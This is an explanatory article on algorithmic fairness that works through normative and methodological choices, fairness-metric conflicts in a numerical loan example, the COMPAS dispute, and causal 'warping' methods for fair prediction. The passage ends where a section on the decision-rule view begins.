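# Normative and methodological choices in algorithmic fairness

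## What is decided when an automated decision system is built

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how computer systems that make decisions about people, or help officials make them, can treat those people unfairly. Banks use such systems when deciding whom to lend to, employers when deciding whom to hire, and courts when deciding whom to hold before trial. An automated decision-making system is the whole process of using data about people to decide how to treat them. It usually includes a model that gives each person a score (the estimated probability of some outcome), a decision rule that turns the score into an action, and some human steps around both.

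*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) catalogues the choices people make, often without stating them, before an automated decision system can run. Someone must decide whether to predict anything at all, which outcome to predict, which data to learn from, what sort of model to fit, which fairness metric to check (a statistic that compares how a system treats or misjudges different groups), where to set the cut-off, and what happens to the people on either side of it.

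The choices in that list are of two kinds, normative and methodological. A normative choice depends on what people ought to value, permit or owe one another, and data alone cannot settle it. One example is whether a bank may hold an applicant's age against them. A methodological choice concerns how to measure, estimate or test something once somebody has specified it, such as whether the bank has enough records of past loans to estimate a default rate within one percentage point.

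The distinction rests on a point usually credited to David Hume, that statements about how things are do not by themselves entail a statement about how they ought to be. Mitchell and colleagues apply this point to crime data. If statisticians could measure crime perfectly, their data would have no statistical bias, which is a systematic mismatch between a sample and the world as it is. The data would still be biased in a normative sense, because crime rates reflect objectionable social structures, including the way a society defines crime.

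In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) count three questions as normative. The first is in what respect two people must be alike to deserve the same treatment in a given decision. They call this task-specific equality, and for income tax it is usually earnings. The second is which characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity, are protected attributes that must not count against a person. The third is how treatment should rise or fall with task-specific equality. Machine learning then estimates whatever nobody can observe directly, such as the probability that a defendant will reoffend.

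That is tidy, and for some steps it works. Others contain both kinds of question at once.

### Whether to predict, and what

The decision to predict at all looks entirely normative. Skirpan and Gorelick (2017), in *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*, separate the question of whether it is fair to build a given system from the questions of whether a fair technical approach exists and whether the results are fair. In their example, researchers had tacitly accepted that predicting people's mental health from their social media posts was fair, but when Facebook sorted teenagers by whether they felt "insecure" or "worthless", many users were angry. Showing that the predictions were accurate would not have answered their objection. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) puts the question of whether a system should have power over people before the question of how fairly it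 uses that power. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, would treat a class of predictive decision systems as illegitimate unless the developer shows how a system avoids a set of recurring flaws.

Even here, some of the work is empirical. An aid agency can score individuals and help those with the greatest predicted need, or it can direct money to whole units such as neighbourhoods. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) reports a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which scoring individuals does better only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high. An agency that already knows what it wants to achieve can use this finding to choose between the two approaches, but it cannot use the finding to choose its aim.

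The range of actions considered matters as much as the aim. Mitchell and colleagues point out that lenders usually consider only whether to grant or refuse a loan, though they could also offer a longer term at lower interest. A court that chooses between release, bail and detention could instead send text reminders of hearings or pay for transport and childcare. A fairness metric compares how an institution distributes the options it considers, but cannot show whether any of them is acceptable.

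The next choice is the target variable, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. It is often a stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. A lender cares about creditworthiness, which nobody has measured. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes how creditworthiness is usually translated into the probability of missing a payment. An employer who wants "good" sales staff may settle for predicting sales figures, because those are easy to monitor.

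Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give an unusually close account of how such translations happen, because one of them spent six months working in a corporate data science team. A subsidiary of the company, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people who needed finance and had poor credit. Its managers wanted to improve the quality of these "leads". After some argument, they agreed that a good lead was a person whom a particular dealer would finance, so the natural target was each dealer's own decision. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores. It had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, because US credit law barred the company from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent. The ranges from different suppliers also overlapped. Business analysts then recalled the market wisdom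 that a score above 500 greatly improved the odds of approval, and "quality" came to mean a credit score above 500. For scores around 500, where accuracy mattered most, the models did slightly better than a coin flip at best, and the company eventually halted the project.

The CarCorp team gave only methodological reasons for switching from dealer decisions to credit scores: missing records, inconsistent ranges, and an easier classification task. But the switch also changed who counted as a good lead, which is a normative question. Someone with a score of 480 whom a particular dealer would have financed went from being a good lead to a bad one. Passi and Barocas found that teams rarely formulate problems with explicit normative considerations in mind, and CarCorp fits that description.

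The target can also put a protected group at a disadvantage before anyone fits a model. Passi and Barocas describe three ways this can happen: the outcome may be more common in one group than another, records may capture it less accurately for one group, or it may be harder to predict for one group from the available data. Inaccurate records are the worst case. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a model that uses arrests as a proxy for crime will learn that pattern, and its measured accuracy can look good because the test data contain the same distortion.

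### The data and the model

Many choices about data belong to statisticians. A lender, for example, has no repayment records for the people it refused. The modeller can extrapolate from approved borrowers, or assume that the people whom past loan officers always refused would all have defaulted. Mitchell and colleagues criticise assumptions of the second kind on methodological grounds, as convenient but unlikely to hold. They also criticise how repayment is measured. Some credit records count only loans from formal institutions, and immigrant communities have historically borrowed more from informal lenders, so the records understate how reliably members of these communities repaid.

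Some similar decisions about data have a different justification. US credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. Mitchell and colleagues report that the designers of one pretrial risk tool stopped counting missed court dates after a set period. Someone can support such a rule even if they think an old bankruptcy still has predictive value, because the rule expresses a judgement about how long a past failure should count against a person. In the model's data, the rule appears as a missing column.

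Choices about the model itself are more technical, and their effects are harder to see. The choice of inputs can change which of two people scores higher. Different functional forms can give different estimates for individuals and different gaps between groups. A modeller may prefer a simple point system to a more flexible model because people can understand it and catch its errors. The usual performance measures also count every mistake of a given type as equally bad. Mitchell and colleagues compare refusing someone a loan for education with refusing someone else a loan of similar size for a holiday home. An accuracy measure gives the two refusals equal weight, which is an assumption rather than an empirical finding.

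Skirpan and Gorelick call the search for a fair technical approach a set of methodological questions "perhaps best suited for experts". One of these questions is whether the available features are a "close and fair approximation" of what the modeller wants to predict. Experts can test how close the approximation is, but the three normative questions were supposed to have dealt with fairness already.

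### Fairness metrics in a loan example

Two groups, A and B, with 1,000 loan applicants each, can illustrate the metrics. A model scores each applicant's probability of repayment as either 0.8 or 0.2. In A, 750 people score 0.8 and 250 score 0.2. In B, 250 score 0.8 and 750 score 0.2. The model is calibrated, which means that in both groups about 80% of the people who score 0.8 would repay, as would about 20% of those who score 0.2. So 650 people in A would repay and 350 in B, which makes the groups' base rates 65% and 35%.

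The lender approves everyone at 0.8 and refuses everyone at 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, of all applicants | 750 of 1,000 (75%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 600 of 650 (92%) | 200 of 350 (57%) |
| Approved, of those who would default | 150 of 350 (43%) | 50 of 650 (8%) |
| Would repay, of those approved | 600 of 750 (80%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |

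Each row corresponds to a fairness metric. Equal approval rates, also known as statistical or demographic parity, would require the percentages in the top row to match across groups. The next two rows show the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Repayment is the "positive" outcome, so a false positive is an approved applicant who would default. A system has error rate balance if both rates match across groups, and it has predictive parity if the positive predictive value, shown in the bottom row, matches.

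This lender satisfies predictive parity exactly but fails the other fairness criteria by a wide margin. Applicants who would have repaid have a 43% chance of being refused in group B, compared with 8% in group A.

Mitchell and colleagues connect the metrics to points of view. Error rates sort people by what they would actually do. This is closer to the applicants' view that two people who would both repay should have the same chance of a loan. Predictive parity sorts people by the decision they received, so it suits the lender, who knows the score now and will learn the outcome later, if ever. Equal approval rates ignore the outcome, which can make sense when outcome records are poor or when someone considers the difference between the groups unjust, even if it is measured accurately.

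Even the arithmetic for comparing two groups involves a choice. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that using a difference or a ratio to compare two proportions may affect how unfair a system appears. In the loan example, the true positive rates differ by 35 percentage points, and so do the false positive rates. But the ratio is 1.6 to 1 for true positives and 5.6 to 1 for false positives, so an auditor who compares ratios will find the gap in false positive rates much larger.

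The lender also chooses a cut-off score, which sets how many good borrowers it will refuse to avoid a bad loan. Mitchell and colleagues describe the common default of a single cut-off for everybody, which treats people with the same score alike whatever their group. This rule is also the most profitable if, among other assumptions, the scores are close to the true probabilities and every mistake of a given type costs the same.

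### Why the metrics conflict

To equalize the error rates, the lender can approve 555 of the 750 high scorers in A, chosen at random, together with all 250 high scorers in B and a random 195 of B's low scorers. In both groups it now approves 68% of those who would repay and 32% of those who would default. It still makes 1,000 loans, but 317 of them default instead of 200. The repayment rate among approved borrowers, which was the same in both groups, is now 80% in A and 54% in B. The lender has also turned away 195 people in A with a score of 0.8 while lending to 195 people in B with a score of 0.2.

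If the lender wants equal approval rates instead, it might approve the 500 people with the highest scores in each group. Then 80% of approved borrowers in A repay, compared with 50% in B.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that no risk score, however it is designed, can meet three conditions at once unless the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not.

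The proof is short. Add up the scores of everyone in a group. Calibration makes the total equal to the number of people who repay: 750 people at 0.8 contribute 600 points, and 600 of them repay. Now let *x* be the average score of people who would default and *y* the average score of people who would repay. The other two conditions require the same *x* and the same *y* in both groups, so for A and B

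$$350x + 650y = 650$$

$$650x + 350y = 350$$

These two lines cross only at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so everyone who would default must score 0 and everyone who would repay must score 1, which is perfect prediction. With equal base rates, the two equations would coincide, and many values of *x* and *y* would satisfy both. The actual averages in the example are 0.46 and 0.75 in A, and 0.25 and 0.54 in B. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

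Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a matching result for yes-or-no decisions. If *p* is a group's base rate, PPV its positive predictive value, and FPR and TPR its false and true positive rates, then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

This follows from arithmetic and holds for any set of yes-or-no decisions. If two groups have the same PPV (below 100%) and different base rates, they cannot also share both error rates. Suppose a better model for B let the lender approve 92% of B's good borrowers, as in A, with 80% of approved borrowers still repaying. B's false positive rate would be 12%, and A's would still be 43%.

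Neither proof depends on a computer, and Kleinberg and colleagues stress that a panel of human decision-makers faces the same constraint. Both proofs take the recorded outcome and the groups as given, but these come from the earlier choices about target and data. For example, whether two groups have different base rates can depend on whether the builders count crimes or arrests.

### The dispute over COMPAS

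The conflict became public through COMPAS, a tool from Northpointe (now Equivant) that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016, the investigative news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. It counted a new arrest as reoffending and any score above 4 as "higher risk". Here the positive outcome is a bad one, reoffending, so a false positive is a defendant labelled higher risk who did not reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been labelled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had been labelled low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

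Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label meant much the same for everyone. Among defendants with that label, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. These percentages come from ProPublica's own tables, so the dispute was hardly about arithmetic. Chouldechova put the base rates of reoffending in the data at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The formula shows that error rates must be unequal when base rates differ this much and predictive values are this similar. Some critics had said that ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance in error rates remained at a cut-off of 7.

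ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which people to compare. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) connect each side's metric to a complaint that a person might make. Before a decision, someone might wish to belong to the other group because its members can expect better treatment for the same behavior. If people's preferences do not depend on their group, a yes-or-no system must have balanced error rates, ProPublica's standard, to avoid giving anyone this reason for envy. After the decision, someone might object that the same label implies something worse about members of their group. Predictive parity, Northpointe's standard, removes that complaint. Both complaints are reasonable, and the Broward County data cannot show which matters more.

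Some errors can be corrected by checking the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled its two-year dataset, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affected the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Checking the dates was enough to correct it, without anyone having to change their view of justice, but the correction did not settle the dispute over the metrics.

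The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe was about race, but it could have been about sex. ProPublica also reported that 61% of men with a high-risk score reoffended, compared with 48% of women, so by Northpointe's standard the tool as Broward County used it was unfair to women. (Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which the county did not use.) Allen Downey's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) calculates that correcting this would require a cut-off of about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women, which would leave false positive rates of 39% for men and 9% for women. Which groups to compare is also a normative choice, and both sides had made it before they began to calculate.

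### From score to treatment

How much these gaps matter depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives the maximum penalty to high-risk defendants and the minimum to the rest. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentences of the two groups then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. With ProPublica's figures and penalties twelve months apart, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts.

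The US federal courts use a different tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to direct efforts at reducing risk, and Chouldechova describes what a high score can bring there as a benefit. If the benefit is real, a false positive gives someone help they did not need, and the person wrongly rated low has the grievance. The same table of errors would therefore support opposite complaints, depending on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

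People disagree about who should make which choice when an automated decision system is built. Bothmann and colleagues hold that society should answer the normative questions first and experts should then estimate what follows, and they try this approach on the COMPAS data. Others would keep values out of the prediction and put them into the decision rule, which compares a score with a threshold. Some philosophers and statisticians disagree with both views, arguing that values enter at every step of modelling, including the steps that look purely technical. Some critics think that sorting the choices matters less than asking which institutions have the power to make them, and whether those institutions should be scoring people at all.

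## The view that society fixes the values first and experts then estimate

Bothmann and colleagues base their account on Aristotle's rule that fair treatment means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. The rule settles very little on its own, because any two people are alike in some respects and different in others. Aristotle remarks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that everyone wants goods to go to people according to their worth, but that democrats, oligarchs and aristocrats each mean something different by worth. Bothmann and colleagues want society to define what worth means for each kind of decision. Experts then estimate how much of it each person has.

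They put the rule as a formula:

$$t = s(w)$$

Here *w* is a person's measure of task-specific equality, which Bothmann and colleagues call "worthiness" and, in later papers, "merit". The function *s* is the decision rule, and *t* is the resulting treatment. Two people with the same *w* get the same *t*, even if they differ in other ways. Aristotle meant a simple proportion, in which someone with twice the worth gets twice the share, but the formula allows any *s*. Under a progressive income tax, *w* is earnings and *s* rises faster than earnings. For a lender with a cut-off, *w* is the probability of repayment and *s* changes from refusal to approval at a single value of *w*.

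Two of the three normative questions, what *w* and *s* should be, are visible in the formula. If a public bank decided that loans should go to the people who most need them, *w* would be need, and no repayment records could prove that choice wrong. The third question, which attributes are protected, does not appear in the formula because its answer changes how experts must calculate *w*, and most of the theory is about that change.

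### Accuracy as a condition of fairness

Bothmann and colleagues hold that only a treatment can be fair or unfair. A model produces an estimate, which is not yet a treatment, so in their view the model cannot be unfair in itself. It can induce unfairness when somebody acts on the estimate.

Suppose two applicants each have a 0.8 probability of repaying, but the model scores one at 0.8 and the other at 0.2. The lender approves the first and refuses the second, so it treats equals unequally, even though the two could be of the same sex, age and ethnicity. Bothmann and colleagues call this descriptively unfair treatment, because society defined *w* as it wished but the experts measured it badly. Treatment is normatively unfair when *w* still carries the effect of an attribute that society has decided must not count, which can happen even when the experts measure *w* perfectly.

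Good prediction is therefore necessary for fairness, and Bothmann and colleagues use this point to argue against the common belief that fairness and accuracy conflict. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) lends that belief some support. It notes that fairness constraints may reduce the decision-maker's utility, and that US employment law recognises this tension through the doctrine of business necessity, which may allow an employer to use a proxy for a protected attribute if it cannot otherwise achieve enough utility. The two positions are compatible because they use "accuracy" to mean different things, as the loan example below will show.

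The theory also requires a much stricter kind of accuracy than the calibration described earlier. A model must be individually well calibrated, meaning that each score equals that person's own probability given everything about them, measured or not. The loan model is calibrated within group B, but the 750 people there who score 0.2 could be 600 people whose own probability is 0.1 and 150 whose own probability is 0.6. The lender would refuse all of them, and the group figures would not reveal the error. Nobody can check an individual probability directly, since each person repays a given loan or defaults on it only once. It is also unclear what that probability would be, because given everything about a person it might be close to 0 or 1, in which case *w* would just be the outcome.

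Bothmann and colleagues relax the standard to a tolerable error and suggest checking calibration within subgroups. This helps, but such checks have limits, which the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich described in a keynote summarised by Weerts, Pechenizkiy and colleagues (2025), in *Fourth European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (EWAF’25)*. As an auditor combines attributes, the number of groups grows exponentially and the sample in each one shrinks. Ten yes-or-no attributes would split the 2,000 loan applicants into 1,024 groups averaging about two people each. An auditor who checks fewer groups has to choose them, and Himmelreich warns that people could choose the groups that give the result they want. So even testing for descriptive unfairness, which the theory leaves to experts, requires first choosing a tolerance and a list of groups.

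### A world in which the protected attribute has no effect

Suppose that women in some country have smaller savings because employers have paid them less, and that people with smaller savings default more often. An accurate model will give women lower scores. Deleting the gender column will not help much, because the savings column carries the same information.

Bothmann and colleagues respond by comparing people in a fictitious, normatively desired (FiND) world, where protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other variables. Two people count as equals if they would have the same *w* in that world. Experts therefore have to use real records to estimate what each person's *w* would be there.

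The FiND world is one candidate for a new "ground truth" for fair systems. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) points out that such systems need one, because they cannot learn purely from data contaminated by unwanted bias, and that nobody has settled what it should be.

To describe it, experts draw a causal graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable affects another. *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker, 2023) gives an example based on German credit records. Gender, the protected attribute, and age each have arrows to the amount of credit a person requests, to whether the person has small savings, and to credit risk. The FiND world has the same graph without the three arrows from gender. A person with small savings can still be a worse risk than one with large savings, and an older applicant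 can still differ from a younger one, but women and men of the same age no longer tend to differ.

### How the data are warped

Nobody has records from the FiND world, so experts must approximate it by altering real records, which Bothmann and colleagues call warping. Their 2023 paper specifies how to do this with what they call rank-preserving interventions. With men as the reference group, the procedure for a 40-year-old woman is as follows.

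1. Find her rank among women of her age for the amount of credit requested. Say she is at the 70th percentile. Replace her amount with the amount at the 70th percentile among men of her age.
2. Do the same for savings.
3. In the training data, do the same for the outcome. Find her rank among women with her real features, then take the outcome at that rank among men with her warped features.
4. Train an ordinary prediction model on the warped records. When a new woman applies, warp her features in the same way before scoring her.

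A woman's position among women becomes her position in the whole population. With yes-or-no variables, the warped value can be a fraction, so someone without a science degree may be entered into the model as 0.6 instead of 0. Developers don't need to add a fairness metric to the training, because the data are supposed to be fair already and the model only has to predict well.

The paper gives three reasons for preferring this kind of intervention. First, it guarantees a world in which gender has no effect on the outcome. Second, it changes only what lies downstream of gender, which avoids having to make sense of "changing" a person's gender or race, an idea that philosophers have criticised heavily. Third, it comes as close to fairness for individuals as the paper considers possible. No data can reveal what a particular woman's savings would have been in another world, so the paper uses her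 rank instead and calls the result "quasi-individual" fairness.

The FiND approach differs from counterfactual fairness, a similar-sounding idea that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Counterfactual fairness calls a prediction fair if the model would have made the same one had the person belonged to the other group. The FiND approach allows the real-world and warped-world predictions to differ. If a woman scores 0.3 in the real world and 0.9 in the warped one, the lender should act on the 0.9, and the difference measures how much the real world has disadvantaged her. Counterfactual fairness also does not always equalize metrics across groups, whereas the FiND world does so by construction.

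### Refitting COMPAS

Bothmann and colleagues illustrated the approach on the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute. For each Non-White defendant, they compared the predictions of reoffending from a model of the real records and a model of warped records. The warped prediction was 9.2 percentage points lower on average. It was lower for 76% of Non-White defendants and higher for 24%.

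Subtracting 9.2 points from every Non-White defendant's score would have lowered all of their scores. Warping instead moves each variable separately and then fits a new model, in which the same feature can count for more or less than before, so some defendants' scores rise. Some of these increases may be estimation error. If they are real, the theory implies that these defendants currently benefit from the effects of race in the records, and a court that adopted the method would have to tell about a quarter of Non-White defendants that an adjustment for racial fairness had raised their predicted risk.

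Warping also changes the outcome, so in principle it should remove the effect of unequal policing. It cannot separate that effect from a real difference in offending, but it does not have to under the strict definition, which treats both as effects of race and requires removing both. Critics who think the records are wrong would therefore get the same correction as those who think the records are accurate but unjust.

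### Measuring one person's disadvantage

*Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's privilege score as the real-world prediction minus the prediction in the fair world. In a fictional example, a bank rejects Amina's mortgage application because its model puts her probability of repayment at 0.3. In a world without gender effects it would be 0.97, so her privilege score is −0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to −0.55.

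They then divide the score among the arrows that leave gender. Amina has no degree in science or engineering, which accounts for −0.25, and no leadership role, which accounts for −0.12. The remaining −0.30 comes from the difference between the two models once her features have been warped, and suggests direct discrimination or the effect of an unmeasured factor. The breakdown matters because the bank may regard career path as a legitimate reason to see a higher risk, which would still leave the −0.30 unexplained. An expert can calculate these three numbers, but whether the first two should count against Amina is a normative question.

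They analysed 14,758 real mortgage applications from Louisiana in 2022. Non-white applicants had an average privilege score of −0.25. With the other features held constant, white applicants' scores were about 0.22 higher, compared with 0.10 in Wisconsin and 0.04 in New York County. In Louisiana, most of the gap did not run through loan amount, loan purpose or debt. The data had no variable for credit history, so the unexplained part could reflect lenders' prejudice, differences in credit history, or both. The source of the gap was clearer in law school records. For Black students, the average privilege score for passing the bar exam was −0.149, and −0.111 of this ran through the admissions test, the LSAT. The paper concludes that policies for racial equality should aim to equalise LSAT scores. This assumes that raising a student's LSAT score would improve their chance of passing the bar,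 which depends on an arrow the researchers drew in their graph.

### Whether the trade-offs disappear

If protected attributes have no effect on the outcome, groups have equal base rates, which is one of the exceptions to the result that fairness metrics conflict. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) uses this to argue that the FiND world resolves the conflicts among metrics and between fairness and accuracy.

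They first simulated credit applications in a real world and in its FiND counterpart, so that both were known. They trained eleven models on the real-world data, with a penalty on the gap between the groups' average predictions that ranged from zero to full strength. As the penalty grew, the models became less accurate on real-world test data but more accurate on FiND test data. The usual trade-off reversed only because the test data changed. The penalty pushes models to predict equal rates for the groups, which makes them more accurate where the rates are equal.

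They then analyzed 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, about 5% from Black applicants and the rest from white applicants. Lenders had approved 67.9% of the white applicants and 48.6% of the Black applicants. The table shows the gaps between the two groups for a model of the real data and for models of data altered by either warping or fairadapt, a related method from Drago Plečko and Nicolai Meinshausen that gives each person a "fair twin" with the protected attribute set to a baseline value.

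| Gap between groups, in percentage points | Real data | Fairadapt | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted approval rate | 19.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| False positive rate | 16.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| False negative rate | 17.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Positive predictive value | 10.9 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| *Accuracy (AUC)* | *0.716* | *0.712* | *0.713* |

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen approved application above a randomly chosen refused one. AUC hardly changes, while all four gaps nearly close.

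This demonstrates well that the software does what its designers intended, but it is weaker evidence that anybody has escaped a trade-off. Each model's accuracy is measured on its own version of the data, and the altered versions have different outcomes too. The outcome is also the lender's decision, so the figures don't measure who would have repaid. Leininger and colleagues openly state the assumption behind the argument. They write that equal base rates are justified if we presume that the real differences are "entirely attributable to historical discrimination" and to bias in data collection. Attributing the differences entirely to these causes is a strong assumption, and no model in the study tests it.

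### Warping the loan example

The two groups of loan applicants show what happens when the warped scores go back to work in the real world. In A, 750 people score 0.8 and 250 score 0.2. In B the numbers are reversed. Suppose society has made group membership a protected attribute, and that the whole gap is an effect of it. With A as the reference group, B must end up with the same distribution as A. The 250 high scorers in B stay at 0.8, the next 500 by rank move from 0.2 to 0.8, and the last 250 stay at 0.2. (All 750 low scorers have the same score, so something other than the score must rank them. Assume that a lottery does.)

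The lender again approves everyone at 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B, in the warped data | Group B, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, of all applicants | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 92% | 92% | 86% |
| Approved, of those who would default | 43% | 43% | 69% |
| Would repay, of those approved | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Every metric matches in the warped data, but the 500 people whose scores rose are as likely to default as before. About 100 of them will repay, and were wrongly refused under the old rule. The other 400 will default. The lender now makes 1,500 loans, 600 of which will default, compared with 200 out of 1,000 under the original rule. The impossibility result still holds for the real outcomes, as the last column shows.

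Leininger and colleagues reply that real defaults are themselves a product of the history the method is meant to correct, so using them to judge the method brings the old unfairness back in. They appeal to substantive equality in European law, under which decision-makers should work against past inequalities as well as avoid adding new ones, and they accept that this can be understood as a form of affirmative action. That position is coherent and many people hold it, but it changes the meaning of the score. For those 500 people, 0.8 is an estimate of what they would do if their group had never been disadvantaged. A lender that has to set money aside for losses still needs the 0.2. The claim that fairness requires accuracy still holds, but only if accuracy means accuracy about the FiND world, while *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* is concerned with the decision-maker's utility in the real world.

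The 400 defaults also have a cost, and the borrowers will bear some of it. Who should bear it is also a normative question, but not one of the three.

### The choice of reference group

The example used A as the reference group. Using B instead would remove the effect of group membership just as completely. In A, 500 people would fall from 0.8 to 0.2, and the lender would approve 250 people in each group, for a total of 500 loans rather than 1,500. It would turn away 400 people in A who would have repaid.

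Bothmann and colleagues write in their 2023 paper that several FiND worlds are possible, that one could also choose a reference "in between", and that all of these are equally valid from the standpoint of fairness. In their experiments, the main effect of switching the reference was a general shift in the level of everyone's predictions. This shift is harmless if the lender has money for exactly 1,000 loans, since each group can expect about 500 of them whichever reference the expert picks. But if the lender uses a fixed cut-off, the shift triples the number of loans. The reference would also affect how many people a court jails if it detains everyone above a given risk. Fewer Non-White defendants would go to jail if White defendants were the reference, and more White defendants would if Non-White defendants were. An expert who treats the reference group as a technical setting would be choosing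 between these outcomes for the court.

### Which effects to remove

In the strict FiND world, the protected attribute has no effects, which would be absurd for some decisions. A clinic that schedules breast cancer screening, for example, should not assume that men and women have the same risk. The framework can allow for this difference only if society leaves sex unprotected for that decision or makes an exception for some causal paths.

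Other researchers routinely make such exceptions. They sort the paths from a protected attribute to the outcome into fair and unfair ones and remove only the unfair ones. In 2023, Bothmann and colleagues defended the stricter position by citing the many laws, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, that forbid discrimination on the basis of a protected attribute. They read these laws as making it irrelevant which path the effect follows. US law seems less strict, given its doctrine of business necessity. Bothmann and colleagues have since softened their position, and Leininger and colleagues report that the core theory now has a version for cases where society considers certain paths admissible.

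This concession is sensible, but it means that base rates can differ even in the FiND world once an admissible path connects group to outcome. If admissible paths left 250 of the 500 rescored people in B at 0.2, B's base rate there would be 50%, compared with 65% in A, and the conflict among the metrics would return. Resolving the trade-offs therefore depends on the strict version. Society would also have to answer many more than three questions, because it would have to decide whether each path is admissible, including whether Amina's choice of degree is her own affair or an effect of her gender.

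### Drawing the graph

All of this depends on having the right causal graph. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker assume correct graphs throughout and say this may be an "optimistic (and untestable)" assumption. The graph in their credit example is an illustration, and they do not claim evidence for it. In defence, they argue that epidemiologists also do useful work with graphs drawn from expert knowledge.

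*Privilege Scores* tests the effect of using a wrong causal graph. In the simulated data, the protected attribute affected age, but the graph used to estimate privilege scores lacked this arrow. The mean squared error rose from 0.012 to 0.017 for the paper's own warping method, and from 0.011 to 0.024 for fairadapt. The loss for warping is modest, but the simulation was small and only one arrow was missing. The test also treats a wrong graph purely as a source of estimation error, although whether to include the arrow may be a dispute about justice.

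Suppose the members of B are younger than those of A, and that younger people in both groups default more often. Without an arrow from group to age, the expert compares people of the same age, and the part of the gap in default rates that comes from age stays in the FiND world. Adding the arrow removes that part. Whether group membership affects the age at which people apply for loans is partly an empirical question. But a modeller who lists age as a background variable, as the Wisconsin study does, has also decided that this age difference is allowed to count.

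An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) takes up a deeper objection, made by the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, to drawing race as a node with arrows pointing outwards. Such a diagram treats race as separate from a person's income, neighbourhood and dealings with the police, and as a cause of them. If being Black in the United States partly *consists* in having been treated in these ways, there is no separate cause whose effects an expert could remove. Rank-preserving interventions avoid part of this objection because they never require anyone to imagine the same person with a different race, but they still need a graph in which race is a node and a decision about which arrows leave it.

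### Checking against a world that nobody can observe

Unlike a weather forecaster, an expert who estimates *w* in the FiND world never finds out whether the estimate was right. Warping does well in simulations, where researchers can compare the warped data with FiND data they generated themselves, but this shows only that the method recovers the world they specified.

For real data, Leininger and colleagues propose an indirect check. They increase the penalty on group gaps, as in the simulation, and see whether the models become more accurate on the warped data. In Wisconsin, the models did become more accurate for both methods. They also compare the distributions of the altered variables between groups. These checks can detect a warping that leaves the groups unequal, but they cannot distinguish the right FiND world from other worlds with equal groups, because equality between groups is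 necessary but not sufficient for the FiND world. For example, warping B up to A's level and warping A down to B's would both pass.

Bothmann and colleagues do not claim that there is a single correct answer. As Leininger and colleagues summarise the theory, fairness always depends on normative judgements that vary with the context. *Privilege Scores* recommends drawing the graph "in collaboration with domain experts". That is good advice for the arrows that represent matters of fact, but a domain expert has no special authority over whether age may count against a young applicant, or whether the lender should raise B's scores or lower A's.

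## The view that values belong in the decision rule and not in the prediction

Warping changes the data to correct for past disadvantage, which in turn changes the score. Other researchers would leave the score alone and make the correction in the decision rule that uses it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a preference for fairness "should not change the choice of estimator", the procedure that turns data into predictions. On their view, people who care about equality should want the same predictions as people who don't, but may use them differently, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group.

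The claim goes against the common instinct to "blind" a model to race or sex, which its proponents regard as misguided and possibly harmful. Two of them, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, had helped to prove the impossibility result about conflicts between fairness metrics two years earlier.

### The planner's problem

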